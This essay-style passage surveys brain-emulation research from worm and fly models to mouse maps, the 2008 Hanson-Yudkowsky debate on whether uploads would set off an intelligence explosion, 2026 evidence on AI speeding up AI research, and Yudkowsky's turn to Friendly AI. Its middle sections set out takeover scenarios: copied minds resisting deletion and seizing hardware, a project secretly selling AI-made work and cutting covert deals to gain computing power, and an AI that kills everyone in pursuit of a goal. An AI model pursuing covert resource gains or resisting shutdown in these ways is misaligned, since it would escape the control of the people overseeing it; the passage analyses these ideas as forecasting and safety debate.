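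In a talk in August 2010 he argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 million bytes. It is very repetitive, so he thought it could be compressed to about 50 million bytes. If half of that describes the brain, the design takes up 25 million bytes, which he compared to a million lines of computer code.

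The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked this on his blog within days, after reading a press report of the talk. He objected that the genome is not a program for a brain. Genes specify proteins, and a brain forms only through interactions among those proteins and between neighbouring cells throughout development. Myers argued that Kurzweil would have to simulate all these interactions to get from the genome to a brain. Kurzweil replied that Myers had misread him. He said he had mentioned the genome only to show that the brain's initial complexity was limited, and that he expected scientists to learn the brain's principles by studying brains. He also said he had predicted this would take two decades, not one as Myers had reported.

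The reply refutes the claim that Kurzweil wanted to build a brain from its genes, but it does not justify the number. A recipe for bread can be a few lines long because the baker already has flour, yeast and an oven, and the genome similarly relies on a living cell and a womb. A short description can also take an enormous amount of work to unpack.

Neither man's argument is very relevant to uploading. An adult brain has already developed, so copying it doesn't require simulating growth, and Myers's objection doesn't apply. Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes doesn't help either, because an upload needs the details that experience has added. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 4, 8,000 terabytes, is about 300 million times as large.

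### Leitl's worm

In his message of 29 September 2000, eight years before Koch and Tononi's complaint about the worm, Leitl wrote that individually realistic models of nematodes should be possible in 10 to 15 years, "provided we establish and fund a large project now". Researchers would then move up to the fruit fly, some intermediate animal, the mouse and finally people. He hoped that a working model of the worm would also persuade people to start preserving the brains of the dying.

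His forecast pointed to 2010–2015, and two projects set out to build such a worm around then. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, combined models of the worm's neurons and muscles, and its virtual worm can crawl. Its builders lacked measurements of many electrical properties and had to estimate them from other species. At MIT, David Dalrymple started a rival project, Nemaload, which would use light to disturb the neurons of living worms many thousands of times and record how the rest responded. In 2011 Dalrymple wrote on LessWrong that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025), he abandoned the project, and the problem was still open in 2025.

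Zanichelli and colleagues describe one of the better models, BAAIWorm, from 2024, which has 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles. What it senses changes as it moves, and it crawls towards a chemical source in a realistic zigzag. Its builders checked five neurons against electrical recordings and gave each of the others the properties of the one it most resembled. They then adjusted the synapses until the neurons' activity rose and fell together much as it does in real worms. The model represents worms in general, performs one behaviour and does not learn.

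Another group ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. The group estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

Leitl's forecast therefore failed, although nobody met his condition of a large, well-funded project. Such a project would have had to invent its own tools. Biologists first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and by late 2025 nobody had recorded even 90 per cent of a worm's neurons at once. Modelling worms "individually" also turned out to be demanding, because a model of one worm needs a map of that worm. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, despite their reputation for being wired alike. Some researchers now want to start again from the chemistry.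 The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes modelling the worm from its molecules up, as a test before anyone tries the same with fish, mice and people.

### The fly overtakes the worm

The fly, which Leitl had put after the worm, is now ahead in some respects. In October 2025 a large team released a connectome, a map of every neuron and the connections between them, for the entire central nervous system of one male fruit fly (HHMI Janelia, *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system*, 2025). It covers all 166,000 neurons in the brain, the optic lobes and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The formal publication followed in September 2026, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. Researchers had already mapped a female's brain, so the two can now be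 compared. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* traces the differences between male and female behaviour to a small portion of the neurons, which suggests that the wiring accounts for a good deal of what a fly does.

The best evidence for copying without understanding comes from a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues built from the female map in 2024. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report that describes it. The model has more than 127,000 neurons, all of the same simple kind. Each has a voltage that drifts back towards rest. A signal from another neuron raises or lowers the voltage, depending on whether the sender excites or inhibits. The size of the change is the number of synapses between the two neurons multiplied by a constant. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

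That constant is the same for the whole brain, and it is the only number the team adjusted. They set it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts to about 80 per cent of its maximum. They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to other tastes or to a touch on the antenna, and how silencing particular neurons would change the results. They checked 164 predictions against experiments on real flies, and 91 per cent were right.

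This is impressive for a model that leaves out so much. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas real ones are active at rest, and it treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as if they simply excited their neighbours. But feeding and grooming involve fairly direct paths from a sense organ to a muscle, where a wiring diagram is likely to be most informative, so success there is weaker evidence about memory or moods.

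In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a model of the same general type to a simulated fly's body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but cannot form a memory because its synapses never change. The article's figure of 91 per cent accuracy is probably for Shiu's model, which had no body.

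Realistic walking in a simulated body does not prove that the simulated brain produces it. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how a team connected a fly's simulated body to the wiring of a worm, which has no legs. The worm's neurons received signals from the body's senses, and the team trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a fly. Since a worm's brain contains nothing about walking, the trained network must have produced the walking. The journal's reviewers considered the evidence for this warning solid but asked for more analysis.

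The same caution applies to the hobbyist projects described in *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), which soon had the male fly's connectome playing Doom and trading Bitcoin. A fly's neurons can play Doom only after a person has decided which neurons correspond to which buttons. Training the animal before scanning it, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, would be a much better test, because no one could train a memory into the legs without knowing what the animal had learned.

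### The mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly. The largest densely mapped piece of its brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By the start of 2025, people had checked and corrected the long output fibres of only about 1,700 of those neurons.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing of its neurons by hand another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. AI has since improved the tracing so much that Zanichelli and colleagues expect correction to cost no more than photography for pieces of about a cubic millimetre. They see no fundamental obstacle to a complete map.

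Simulations of rodent brains are much further from being copies. In 2020 the Allen Institute published a model of a patch of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. When the model is given moving stripes as input, its neurons fire at realistic rates and respond most strongly to particular directions, as real ones do. Blue Brain, a Swiss project, modeled a piece of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14 billion synapses. But neither team had a map of the actual connections. The Allen Institute inferred them from statistics, while Blue Brain placed synapses where the branches of two neurons came close together, then removed enough to match the density in real tissue. Such models can resemble rodent cortex in general, but they cannot contain anything a particular animal learned.

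### Why a wiring diagram is not a working brain

The worm is the clearest example of what a wiring diagram leaves out. Researchers used light to activate its neurons one at a time and measured the effect on other neurons, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often took routes that the diagram did not predict, because many travelled outside the synapses. The worm has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift between cells that are not directly connected. Some act within seconds and others over hours.

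| What electron microscopes show poorly or not at all | Why it matters | How the models cope |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | Two synapses that look alike can have very different effects | Count the synapses and multiply by a constant, or adjust the strengths to fit recordings |
| Gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells | They can matter as much as synapses | Shiu's fly model leaves them out |
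| Neuropeptides and similar chemicals | They change how whole circuits respond | The worm models leave out neuropeptides |
| Learning rules | They determine how experience changes the synapses | Keep every synapse fixed |

Neurons with the same wiring diagram can behave differently if their synapses differ in strength. Suppose a neuron receives ten excitatory synapses and eight inhibitory ones, and fires if total excitation exceeds total inhibition. If all the synapses are equally strong, excitation exceeds inhibition by ten to eight, and the neuron fires. If each inhibitory synapse is 1.5 times as strong as each excitatory one, inhibition exceeds excitation by twelve to ten, and the neuron does not fire.

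Modellers fill such gaps with other knowledge, often including what the circuit is for. Shiu's team set their one constant using a feeding circuit that others had already studied closely. Another model from 2024 covered some 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. The researchers took the connections from a map and adjusted the unknown strengths until the model could detect motion in clips from an animated film. Its neurons then developed several properties that biologists had measured in real flies. When the researchers scrambled the connections, the model stopped working well. It therefore depended on both the wiring and the knowledge that this part of the brain detects motion. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what most of a human brain does, let alone of the circuits that hold one person's memories.

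This qualifies Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis without refuting it. They had always said that emulation would need a good understanding of the parts and some of the whole, to test the result. In 2008 they hoped to read the properties of the parts from a scan, but researchers now want recordings of living brains as well. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* lists recording activity as one of three capabilities that emulation needs, along with mapping the wiring and building the model. Recording is a serious problem for large brains. Microscopists can scan dead tissue slowly, over years, but nobody knows how to record every neuron in a living mouse, let alone a person.

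One solution would be to learn how a neuron's appearance and chemistry relate to its behaviour in a small animal, and then apply that knowledge to brains that nobody can record in full. The young zebrafish is the best candidate. It is transparent, has about 100,000 neurons, and sends electrical signals much as mammals do. Researchers have recorded some 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours as it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and they are mapping the wiring of that same fish. If a model built from the map can predict the recording, the case for copying larger brains will be much stronger. If it cannot, researchers will have to find out what else to measure. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the fly team also plans to map young zebrafish next.

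The key findings on the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) suggest that a faithful emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a bee's, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. That would complete the first two steps of Leitl's sequence some twenty years late. A human brain has roughly a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

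## Would copied minds set off an intelligence explosion?

If someone copied a human brain and the copy worked, Hanson expected vast numbers of copies to transform the economy. But an intelligence explosion would also require the copies to make better minds, and each improvement would have to bring the next one sooner.

### Speed, copies and edits

An upload could surpass the original person in three ways. The simplest is speed. An upload running on a computer a hundred times faster than a brain would live through a year in less than four days. An upload could also copy itself, so a company with one good engineer could soon have a hundred. Finally, someone could edit the upload's mind, for example by enlarging its working memory.

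Speed and copying are equivalent only if the copies can divide up the work. A hundred copies can test a hundred designs at once. But if a proof has a hundred steps and each depends on the one before, a hundred copies will finish it no sooner than one, whereas a single upload running a hundred times faster will finish sooner. Only editing an upload, rather than speeding it up or copying it, could make it cleverer.

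Vinge made much the same point in the 1998 discussion. He thought uploading had a "special virtue" because it avoided most people's reasons for believing that superhuman minds were impossible. But in its most conservative form, it would give only weak superhumanity, meaning greater speed. Uploads would not become "much greater within themselves", and even if immortal, they would remain within the limits of the original design. He added that they would still look superhuman to everyone else.

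Weak superhumanity, meaning minds that think faster than humans but no better, could lead to an intelligence explosion if enough of these fast engineers worked out how to edit minds or build a better one from scratch. In November 2008, several writers on Overcoming Bias argued over how fast this would happen and whether the first group to do it would leave everyone else behind.

### Hanson expects easy gains, then hard ones

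*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. "Foom" was their word for a sudden burst of self-improvement. Hanson began on 12 November with UberTool, an imaginary company that would secretly use its tools to improve one another until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. His explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

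On 22 November, in "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson described how he thought uploads would arrive:

1. Once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from their mistakes.
2. One group produces an upload that is sane and cooperative. There are few different ways to copy a brain, so its closest rivals are not much more than a year behind.
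3. The group looks for ways to run the upload more cheaply, checking each time that it is still sane. Costs soon fall by several orders of magnitude, but further savings quickly become hard to find.
4. Some company starts to sell uploads when they cost much less than human workers. Regulators and customers take months or years to accept them, and rivals have time to catch up.
5. The economy speeds up and settles into a new, faster rate of growth.

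Hanson thought the leading company might earn trillions of dollars and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but he did not see how either could go further without a strong world government or a powerful cartel. Humans had pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not learn from human inventions. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because they could copy one another, and he expected knowledge about uploads to leak in the same way.

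Hanson made two claims that need separate answers. If improvements get harder fast enough, there will be no explosion. If knowledge leaks, an explosion may still happen, but many groups will take part in it.

### Shulman's engineers

Carl Shulman replied the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, on Overcoming Bias. He argued that a project that can run an upload for less than a human's wage can also run copies of its own engineers, who already know how its design works. It no longer has to recruit anyone, and only the supply of computers limits its research. He noted that a few thousand people of mixed ability would still be making good progress when the first cheap uploads appeared, so millions of copies of the best of them should make much more, even if each discovery is harder than the last.

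He described the loop with three quantities. The project's stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years it has spent on improving uploads. Its hardware is h, and e is the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then:

yearly growth of s = h × e

As the project learns more, e rises, which speeds up further research. For example, 10,000 units of hardware running one researcher each add 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge a year. If that knowledge doubles e, the same hardware adds 20,000 the next year.

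Shulman suggested several ways to get the hardware. A government could hand over much of its country's computing capacity. A company could have its uploads write music, books and games, and sell them online without saying who had made them. It could also make secret deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. But he thought it absurd to expect a government to leave such a company alone once it understood what the company had.

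Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion". He said that making uploads cheaply would give the project wealth, but that anyone with wealth can pay for research. Yudkowsky objected that the leading project would get its researchers "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson answered that keeping an upload costs the project whatever a customer would have paid for it.

The answer depends on how easily the project can get more computers. Suppose an uploaded engineer needs $10,000 of rented hardware a year and does work for which customers would pay $200,000. If hardware is scarce, an engineer who works on the project's own research can't work for customers, so each one costs the project $200,000 in lost revenue, as Hanson said. But if the project can rent more hardware at the same price, it can add an engineer for its own research for only $10,000 and still serve the customer. A budget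 of $1 billion then pays for 100,000 researchers, while a rival without uploads can hire 5,000. The economist James Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow, but this one would need $20 billion to keep up. The advantage Shulman described is therefore real as long as the project keeps its design secret and other people have computers to spare.

### Would the copies cooperate?

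On 23 November, in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman questioned whether Hanson's economy would stay peaceful. In his example, one of Google's server farms runs millions of copies of Alice, an expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who know the new one, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so Google will delete them. Shulman asked whether millions of people who think alike would accept deletion when most other uploads expected the same fate and might help them resist.

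If the uploads did resist, they would probably take the property of the humans who owned the hardware. If their owners could still make them obey, one project could use the same methods to run an army of uploads and take over the world. Shulman concluded that Hanson could not expect both a peaceful economy and a world without a single ruler.

Hanson replied the next day in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He wrote that people with ordinary personalities in poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the old, mostly without totalitarian governments. He added that lenders would see the danger and try to prevent it. History does show that the poor often put up with a great deal, but none of the people in his examples could think a thousand times faster than their masters.

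In 2010 Shulman proposed a way to make the copies cooperate. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defined a superorganism as a group of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Some people might agree to this because they would regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. He cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Such a group could do three things that uploads who wanted to live could not:

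- It could save an engineer's state when she was rested and at her best, start a fresh copy for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times.
- It could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, or alter their simulated brains to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. It would keep the best as the model for the next generation and delete the rest.
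- It could test a saved copy's loyalty thoroughly, then replace its working copies before experience changed their values.

Saving people at their best gives a one-time gain, but the experiments could keep producing gains, and they would take uploads beyond weak superhumanity without anyone having to understand how the brain works. They need only a reliable test of ability and a willingness to create many damaged minds, since Shulman expected most alterations to cause impairment or mental illness.

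Loyalty would also help a group keep its methods secret, which bears on Hanson's argument about leaks. Hanson questioned that loyalty in 2008, asking whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight or ideologues split into factions. Frequently replacing the copies with an earlier saved state would prevent such splits, but this would be easier with clerks than with researchers, because a researcher restored to last month's state forgets what she has learned since. Shulman would save a new state after each period of study, but the group would then have to test the researcher's loyalty again, because she has had new experiences.

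Shulman expected competition to favour these superorganisms. At subsistence wages, even a modest gain in output would let them outbid other uploads for hardware. They would also be more dangerous in war. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population, ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses as it built new computers. But rival groups could enforce treaties by sending joint teams of inspectors and resetting them regularly so that they could not take secrets home. Several groups might merge into a single world power this way.

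### Why Yudkowsky expected more from AI

Yudkowsky agreed with much of what Shulman wrote in 2008, but he did not think uploads were a good example of an intelligence explosion. In a comment on "Emulations Go Foom", he called them "just people in silicon instead of carbon" and said that Hanson's scenario was "more of the same but faster". He expected that uploads would be hard to modify without superhuman intelligence, and that they would probably all go slowly insane in the same way.

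He also doubted Hanson's claim that engineers could cut the cost of an upload so far without understanding it. He argued that making a copied bird run on a thousandth of the computing power is much harder than copying the bird, and that anyone who could make a human mind run on that much less without driving it mad would also know enough to improve it.

Hanson replied that the first uploads would probably include far more detail than necessary. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a model that tracks the chemicals in each neuron takes about ten million times as much computing as one that tracks only firing and synapses. If the simpler model turned out to be enough, engineers could greatly reduce the computing needed by removing details and checking whether the upload noticed a difference. Yudkowsky's objection would apply once everything left in the model mattered. Uploads could therefore quite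 plausibly be easy to improve at first and hard to improve later.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to keep improving because it could rewrite its own methods of thinking, the same reason he had given in his case for seed AI. Engelbart's mouse had not let engineers do this, and humans could not install an AI's improvements in their own brains. Hanson asked why other AIs could not copy those improvements, and complained on 23 November that he was still waiting for a clear argument.

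The next day Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. With 56 layers of uranium and graphite, each splitting atom would have caused, on average, slightly less than one other atom to split. The 57th layer let the average reach 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was inexact, because a program cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

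In the same post he predicted a sudden change when an AI became able to do AI theory. But uploads of AI researchers could do AI theory from their first day. Shulman had asked Hanson to imagine studying for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that each ran a thousand times faster than a person. He asked whether Hanson really thought he could not write a superhuman AI within a month under those conditions. If Hanson could, uploads could set off an explosion without improving themselves, by building the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind.

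### A worked example

A reader of Shulman's post asked for someone to explain the loop using equations. A simple version has four assumptions:

- A project starts with 1,000 uploaded engineers, and the first improvement takes 1,000 engineer-years, or one year.
- Each improvement halves the cost of running an upload, so the same computers do twice as much engineering.
- Each improvement takes more work than the one before, by a constant factor.
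- The project gets no new hardware, and the engineers can divide up the work perfectly.

If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last and doubles the engineers' output, the second improvement takes 1.5 ÷ 2, or three-quarters of a year. The table shows the time needed for ten improvements, which together raise the project's output about a thousandfold.

| Work needed, compared with the previous improvement | Time needed, compared with the previous improvement | Ten improvements, starting with 1,000 engineers | Ten improvements, starting with 100,000 |
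|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 25 per cent shorter | 3.8 years | 14 days |
| 2 times | The same | 10 years | 37 days |
| 3 times | 50 per cent longer | 113 years | 14 months |
| 4 times | Twice as long | 1,023 years | 10 years |

The first row shows an explosion. The times shrink so fast that infinitely many improvements would take only four years, so something outside the model, such as the limits of physics, must stop the process. The second row shows steady exponential growth. In the last two rows, progress continues but slows so much that it looks like a plateau. If the work triples each time, 1,000 engineers' worth of hardware needs more than 2,000 years to make the twentieth improvement. In general, an explosion occurs if each improvement speeds up the engineers more than it makes the next one harder. Hanson had made the same comparison in 1998 with improvements of 1 per cent.

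Having a hundred times as many engineers divides every time in the table by a hundred, but it doesn't move a project from one row to another. More hardware also only makes everything happen sooner in Shulman's equation, although he had written that ten times the hardware could turn slow improvement into "an immediate explosion". The speedup might be enough for his purposes. If the work triples each time, a project with 100,000 engineers still makes its first five improvements in seven weeks. Its output would rise 32-fold, which would worry its rivals even though progress was slowing down.

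The boundary between an explosion and a plateau is also hard to see at first. If the work grows by a factor of 1.9 with each improvement, ten improvements take 1,000 engineers 8 years, and if it grows by a factor of 2.1, they take 12.6 years. Yudkowsky's reactor went through a huge number of steps in a few minutes, which made the difference obvious, but researchers might need years to find out which side of the boundary their project was on.

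The least realistic assumption is that nothing except engineering takes time. Suppose a factory also needs two months to make new parts for each improvement. Ten improvements then take at least 20 months, however many engineers there are, and output cannot double more than once every two months. This was More's objection about the slow outside world. The delay limits uploads that work on chips or scanners more than those that work only on software.

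Hanson's forecast does not fit any single row of the table, because he expected the difficulty to start low and then rise. A thousandfold fall in cost amounts to ten improvements in the table, so the "several orders of magnitude" he forecast would mean a large jump before the slowdown. How suddenly the jump came would depend largely on how many computers were available when the first upload worked.

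### Idle hardware

Sandberg and Shulman took up that question in a conference talk in October 2010, which Sandberg summarised the next day in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They started from an argument, made by Moravec and others, that computers as powerful as a brain would be cheap by, say, 2040, that human-level AI would follow within 30 years, and that an intelligence explosion would follow that. Critics such as Lanier usually attacked the step from fast computers to AI. Sandberg and Shulman agreed that this step was weak. Since 1970, computers had become about a billion times more powerful and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically.

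They then asked what would follow if the critics were right. If the software is easy to write, the first human-level AI will arrive as soon as some very large computer can run it. There will be no spare hardware for extra copies, so at first the explosion can go no faster than engineers can build computers. If the software is hard to write, computers will keep improving while researchers work on it. When they find the last insight they need, there will be enough hardware to run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones, and the change will be sudden. Sandberg called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang".

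For example, suppose that in 2040 a project can afford the hardware for only one human-level mind, and that computing power per dollar doubles every two years. With the same budget, the project could start with one AI if the software is ready in 2040, 1,024 if it is ready in 2060, and about a million if it is ready in 2080. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue consistently for an explosion that was both late and smooth.

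The argument assumes that the software goes from useless to human-level in one step. In 2000 Sandberg himself told Leitl that companies would find better uses for spare computers, so the unused capacity might shrink gradually. If half-finished AI is worth running, it will already occupy most of the hardware by the time someone completes it. The change could then be late but smooth.

The same reasoning applies to uploads. In "Billion Dollar Bots", another post of 22 November 2008, Miller had imagined them arriving gradually. A group spends $300 million on off-peak computing, enough to use a $3 billion machine for a thousand hours. Its first upload takes ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Nobody can afford many such uploads for years, but everyone can see what is coming. Sandberg hoped for a similar outcome, and suggested speeding up work on brain scanning so that hardware would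 remain the limit. He warned that if neuroscience were the obstacle instead, there would be a hardware overhang for uploads too.

Neuroscience now seems to be the obstacle, since the 2025 report on brain emulation found that good experimental data are scarcer than computing power. By Sandberg's argument, that makes a sudden arrival of uploads more likely. But the computers will not be idle if companies are using them for AI, and anyone who wanted to run uploads would have to outbid those companies for each machine.

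### Evidence from AI research in 2026

Nobody can yet test any of this on uploads. The nearest thing to Shulman's project is an AI company that uses its own models as engineers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying one such company, Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of it.

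The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of four means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next is equal to that of a choice among four equally likely options. Pachocki published OpenAI's own record as a first step.

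In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

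A break in a curve does not show what caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. Once it solved the problem, gw suggested, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, on computers that were already available. gw proposed this as the explanation others had to beat, without claiming it was certain. If gw is right, the break is a small example of Sandberg's idle hardware and required no feedback from AI.

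Perplexity also leaves out part of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning. This is the later stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had nearly the same loss, the measure on which perplexity is based, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

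A 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. It notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to AIs doing the engineering, because they were not yet good enough. Perhaps Anthropic had adopted the same training method later. METR's finding that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025 is consistent with this, but METR thought AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026.

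Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew the boldest conclusion, that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The worked example shows how much this depends on whether the acceleration compounds. One doubling of pace could occur in any row of the table, including those that end in a plateau. To tell the rows apart, someone would have to see whether the next doubling came sooner or later than the last, without a faster supply of computers.

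Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divided the loop into three links and judged each separately:

- Better AI does more research work. Davidson thought METR's evidence made this link look much stronger than before.
- More research work speeds up research as a whole. This looked only slightly stronger, because researchers also need computers for experiments, and the supply of computers might still limit progress to several times its present pace.
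- Faster research produces better AI. This looked a little stronger.

He concluded that an explosion had become more likely but that "it could still go either way". Anthropic's code output is a reason to take the second link seriously. METR's *Notes* (2026) mention the company's report that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. If their research goes only twice as fast, writing code was not the main thing holding it back.

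### What carries over to uploads

Uploaded engineers would need computers both to exist and to run experiments, so every machine they used for a test would leave one fewer to run engineers on. If AI companies find that a shortage of computers keeps extra workers from speeding up research, the same shortage would limit Shulman's millions of copies. If they find that extra workers speed up research despite the shortage, Hanson would have one less reason to expect a plateau.

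Progress in AI is much weaker evidence of how hard it would be to improve an upload. Companies make a better AI largely by changing the training method and training again. An upload's engineers would have to alter a mind that already exists and keep it recognisably the same person, or at least sane. They could fail at that even if AI kept improving itself rapidly.

The race between AI companies somewhat supports Hanson's view on leaks. OpenAI took the lead with reasoning models in 2024, and Anthropic caught up about a year later with a speed-up of similar size. Hanson imagined a similar lead for the first successful upload project. But these companies employ people who change jobs, and they sell their models to the public, so their experience is weak evidence about a project that is staffed by loyal copies and sells nothing.

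## Which route is safer, and how that became the main question

The danger of an intelligence explosion depends on what the minds involved want. In the late 1990s, few people on the lists treated that as an engineering problem. People there argued about which technology would come first and whether they would live to benefit from it. Ten years later, many of the same people were asking which technology would be safest to develop first. Yudkowsky, who had wanted AI as fast as possible, was by then hoping for uploads.

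### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

The quarrel of July 1999 shows the older attitude. When den Otter called the seed AI plan suicidally reckless, Yudkowsky answered that he himself had used almost the same words about attempts to slow the Singularity. Paul Hughes, who sided with den Otter, complained that many AI researchers did not have people's best interests in mind. Yudkowsky told Hughes to add him to the list, because he had openly said that his first allegiance was not to humanity. He was cheerful about this because he still assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it.

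By September 2000 Yudkowsky no longer took this for granted. Jon Reeves had asked the Extropians why an AI would want to be unfriendly, since killing several billion people would take time and energy. Yudkowsky replied on 7 September that it wouldn't have to want to be. It might see no particular difference between people and other matter, and use them "for spare parts". Reeves had also suggested that any intelligent being would value diversity. Yudkowsky asked how that value would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code". A goal of being friendly to humans, he wrote, would be in the AI simply because its programmers had put it there.

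Den Otter had feared a rival that wanted to survive, and Leitl had feared competition among copies. Yudkowsky then argued that even a single AI with no enemies and no survival instinct could kill everyone if its goals didn't take people into account.

The following June, Yudkowsky (2001) developed the idea at nearly book length. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and does not harm them, once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. "Friendly" describes how the AI behaves and does not imply that its mind contains a copy of human friendship. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that works only while the AI is less intelligent than people or believes something false, because such a method would fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

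One of Yudkowsky's examples is a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties' rules are really meant to reduce accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would act on that goal by finding out which side is safer and sending the cars there. Yudkowsky hoped that an ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what was right.

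He also considered an AI that is told to solve a famous mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it, killing everyone. People recognise at once that this is unfriendly. He thought that if an AI fully understood how they made that judgement, its designers might not have to compromise. But as his own reply to Reeves implies, an AI could understand exactly what people would condemn and do it anyway. Designers would also have to make it care, which turned out to be harder than making it understand.

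The document changed what Yudkowsky wanted to build but not how fast he wanted to build it. Its policy section marks regulation and abandoning AI with a minus sign, and selective support for good projects with a plus sign.

Yudkowsky (2008) dates his break with the rush to build AI to late 2002. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would really have done. Even after he accepted that Friendly AI mattered, he had not felt that failure was possible. He had believed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the Singularity would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". He had also told people that a project that slowed down for safety would lose to one that did not. He now saw that beating every rival would not help if the winning design was fatal. He concluded that the right thing to say was "I'm not ready",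 although he thought an AI researcher who said so would lose a great deal of status.

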